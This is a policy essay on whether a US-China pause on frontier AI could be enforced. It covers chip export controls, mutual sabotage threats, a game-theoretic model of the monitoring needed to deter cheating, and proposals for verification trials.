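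In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that an agreement probably needs credible deterrence. States would have to expect that others would detect a violation and respond, in extreme cases with military force. Barnett admits that leaders might be unwilling to commit to this, but expects that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would also be worried enough to act.

Barnett's argument is stronger, mainly because states could not reliably reverse a serious breach. The Soviet Union could undo its breach at Krasnoyarsk by demolishing the radar, but a government that deleted a trained model could not prove that no copies remained. A model is a set of files, about a terabyte for the largest open models, and ordinary training leaves copies on many chips. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can also run on just a few. A penalty that begins after training has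 finished may therefore come too late.

### Chips and rare earths as leverage

The United States could threaten China's supply of chips. Since 19 November 2026, data centres outside the United States have needed an American licence to provide significant computing power to Chinese clients, according to *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* in The Straits Times. An analyst at Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that overseas data centres supply about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms. Tencent's president told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China".

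Estimates of how much China still depends on foreign chips vary widely. Nvidia supplied 34% of the AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026 and Huawei 28%, according to the research firm IDC (The Standard, *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, 2026). Another firm, TrendForce, expects Chinese designs to take nearly 90% of the market for the whole year (Tom's Hardware, *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, 2026). The firms may be counting different things, since TrendForce's forecast concerns high-end chips.

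Sales figures can also miss smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total computing power.

Chinese labs' dependence on Nvidia is clearest in training. The leading labs still rely on its hardware to build their flagship models, especially in the intensive early stages, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. Huawei plans to make about 750,000 of its latest chips this year, far fewer than Chinese firms want, and China is at least ten years behind in making the best chips. But DeepSeek is training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's chips.

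The United States would find it hard to use this dependence to enforce an AI limit. It already restricts China's access to chips for other reasons, and a penalty that applies whether or not China complies gives China no reason to comply. To create an incentive, the United States would have to relax its controls for as long as China kept the agreement, which would give China more chips to use if it broke the agreement later.

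The leverage also weakens with use. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic alternatives, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *US Curbs Push Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance From Nvidia To Local Chips* (2026). The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* suggests this shift may be hard to reverse. The Chinese government has been willing to accept some shortage for the sake of self-reliance, and withheld approval for about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips to enter from Hong Kong. Before the November rule, a contributor to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) called the scarcity "a managed condition rather than a crisis".

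China also has leverage. It can restrict the rare earths that American manufacturers need for missiles and drones, and American data centres rely on many Chinese components, as NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports. Chinese retaliation in the 2025 trade war made Trump back down, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*. Each country can therefore do real economic damage to the other without asking the Security Council. But the damage builds up slowly, and an embargo would not interrupt a secret training run, because chips that a company has already installed keep working after deliveries stop.

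### The threat of sabotage

Either country could use sabotage to interrupt a breach of the limit. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in a 2025 paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, that major powers can deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to disable the projects involved. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. A state could start with covert interference or a cyberattack and, if that failed, bomb the data centre.

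Katzke and Futerman treat the same possibility as a danger of racing. A nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent might prefer a limited attack to permanent weakness. They cite a war game in which states that fell behind in a race to superintelligence regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

Critics of the sabotage proposal point out that states have not agreed how much AI progress would justify a response, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. A rival may also fail to notice the progress in time, since research into better training methods does not need the big data centres that big training runs do. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find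 all such small clusters reliably.

The threat of sabotage could also damage the agreement it was meant to protect. A government that feared an attack would have reason to scatter and hide its chips, but inspectors need them gathered at declared sites. Iran kept inspectors out of its bombed nuclear plants after the strikes of June 2025, and an AI power might do the same if its own sites were attacked.

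### How a pause shortens the response window

Even without sabotage, the injured state can answer a breach by resuming its own development. The history of reciprocity suggests that this works only if the state has enough time. Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates in *Agreements Have a Clock* how much time it would have during a pause in frontier AI.

A leading country and a follower six months behind agree to stop improving their models for 36 months while continuing safety research. The argument then runs as follows:

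1. The follower normally advances through its own research and by picking up what the leader has discovered. At the start, 81% of its progress comes from the leader. If it cheats while the leader stands still, it has less and less to copy as it catches up, so it slows down. It needs 12 months to close the six-month gap, and this catch-up time is the leader's response window.
2. Both countries go on installing chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that their compute doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating later has the same gap to close but more chips, so it closes the gap sooner.
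3. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats without a response gets 3.2, and one that waits while its rival advances gets 0.6. This is a prisoners' dilemma, so the agreement needs monitoring.
4. Monitoring uncovers a secret programme at an average rate of m findings per month. The chance of a finding within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). If the other side finds the programme in time, it restarts, and the cheat's payoff falls from 3.2 to 1.0.
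5. Each country pays 27m for the monitoring. It will not pay more than 1.5, which is what it gains from cooperating instead of racing.

Compliance is at least as good as cheating when

2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw)

This simplifies to m ≥ 0.383/w, so halving the response window doubles the monitoring required. The cost limit caps m at 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 6.89 months.

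| Month of the pause | Response window, in months | Findings per month needed to deter | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so cooperation stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the response window reaches 6.89 months. Neither country's models have improved by then, so an observer comparing them would see no warning.

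If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.45 months would be enough, and cooperation could last until month 31.8. The model stops there because the pause is due to end before a country that cheated could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would need a window of 13.79 months. They start with only 12, so they would never agree.

### How far to trust the dates

Gan chose most of the numbers behind these dates. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from judgments in a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan says that no evidence guides the values governments place on survival and strategic control. The monitoring cost is an assumption too. Changing one input at a time moves the date a long way:

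| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation could hold |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| The injured state needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The injured state needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader's own secret advance also speeds up as compute grows | 12.4 |
| Both do the same safety research, with verification | 25.5 |

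The direction of the result is more believable than any of the dates. More chips make a secret restart faster, so a long pause becomes harder to enforce if companies can keep installing them. Limits on chip production might slow this trend, though better training methods would still shorten the time a restart takes.

The standard of deterrence is also low. At the start of the pause, a 32% chance of timely discovery is enough to make cheating unattractive, which leaves a secret programme with a 68% chance of success. Even with the most monitoring that both countries would pay for, the programme would have about a 51% chance of success. Many governments would refuse an agreement on those terms. Gan also doesn't account for inspections revealing information to an enemy, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control.

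In other ways the model may be too pessimistic. It treats overtaking the paused leader as decisive, but with Gan's own numbers the leader could wait out the pause and still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. The model also covers only one round of decisions, but countries that expected to renew an agreement many times would have more to lose by cheating.

The injured state must also be willing to restart. In the main example it is, because it values racing at 1.0 and waiting at 0.6. But the risk of catastrophe in a race is 40% in that example and 80% in simulations based on the AI Futures Project's scenario. At 80%, the leader would rather fall behind than join the race, so its threat to restart is not credible. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation can then last only until month 10.4.

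Fear of catastrophe makes cheating less attractive, as Katzke and Futerman argue, but it also makes the other side less willing to respond by racing. Gan's example puts the risk of catastrophe from cheating alone at 20%. If that risk exceeded 34% and the other numbers stayed the same, cheating alone would no longer be worthwhile, and the game would become a trust dilemma. Whether the two countries need a credible threat may therefore depend on how dangerous each thinks its own secret project would be.

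### Why near-equal rivals have less time

A lead gives a country time because its rival has to erase the lead before gaining an advantage. The main example is favorable to deterrence because the follower depends on copying and slows down as it approaches the leader. A follower that relies on its own research does not slow down this way. If it had as much compute as the leader and was six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and cooperation could not start unless monitoring became cheaper.

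If the two countries were equal, a secret advance would immediately put the cheating country ahead. The other would have time to respond only if a small lead did not matter. If a lead became decisive after six months of full-speed progress, cooperation could never start at Gan's monitoring cost. If it became decisive after 12 months, cooperation could last until month 12.4.

Past treaties suggest that reciprocity works best between rough equals, but in Gan's model equals have less time to catch each other cheating. An agreement may therefore work only if the gap between the two countries falls within a narrow range.

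Finke puts the American lead at about seven months, close to the lag in Gan's main example, but the resemblance is weaker for compute. In Gan's example, the follower's own research equals what 1.7% of the leader's compute would produce. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about an eighth of the world's AI compute, which is at least a seventh of what the United States has. Unless Chinese labs use their chips much less productively, the real response window is probably shorter than 12 months.

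American chip controls may lengthen the time China would need to catch up. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months to its catch-up time. Offering China more chips for complying would shorten that time, so the most obvious incentive to keep the agreement would also make it harder to enforce.

### Leverage over weaker states

The same tools are much stronger against other countries. The November rule also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Straits Times reports that bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre, and that at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in South-East Asia. These countries had not broken an AI agreement, and they cannot retaliate on China's scale.

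In the deterrence condition, the loss L is large for a country that cannot replace the chips, and the probability p is high because Washington can act without a vote. Finke expects the members of an AI agreement to press others to join. Barnett thinks the members could manage a few holdouts through diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force.

This pressure works best if the United States and China apply it together. Huawei has bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government, and NDTV reports that Washington scrambled to make a counteroffer. While the two compete for customers, a country that one of them cuts off can turn to the other.

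### What would settle the question

Governments could test some of the assumptions before signing anything. In a trial, one team could hide a forbidden training run among the ordinary work of a monitored data centre while inspectors from the other country looked for it. This would replace the detection rate and cost that Gan assumed with measured ones. The ability to find secret sites would be harder to test. Scher lists 28 possible ways to verify limits on research, including rewards for whistleblowers and international search warrants, but some are not ready for use. If clusters too small to detect could advance the frontier, spending more on inspections would not help much.

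The November chip rule will provide evidence about leverage and catch-up time. If Chinese labs fall well behind over the next year, the United States has real leverage over them. Their falling behind would also suggest that they had relied heavily on their own computing power, in which case a secret restart could be fast. If they keep pace, with DeepSeek's V5 running on Huawei chips, the leverage is weaker. How they kept pace would also matter, because a pause would slow labs that had copied American models but not those that had relied on their own research.

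Public statements are poor evidence of how much either government fears a race. Slowing its own leading developer or letting foreign inspectors into an important data centre would be better evidence, because either step would require a sacrifice. At the start of December 2026, neither government had agreed to either step.

Modeling cannot show whether the two countries would carry out their threats. A modest agreement, such as one requiring advance notice of large training runs, would let them demonstrate at low risk whether they would. The first time one side sent a notice late or not at all, the other would have to decide whether to ignore the violation, withhold its own notices for a while, or leave the agreement.
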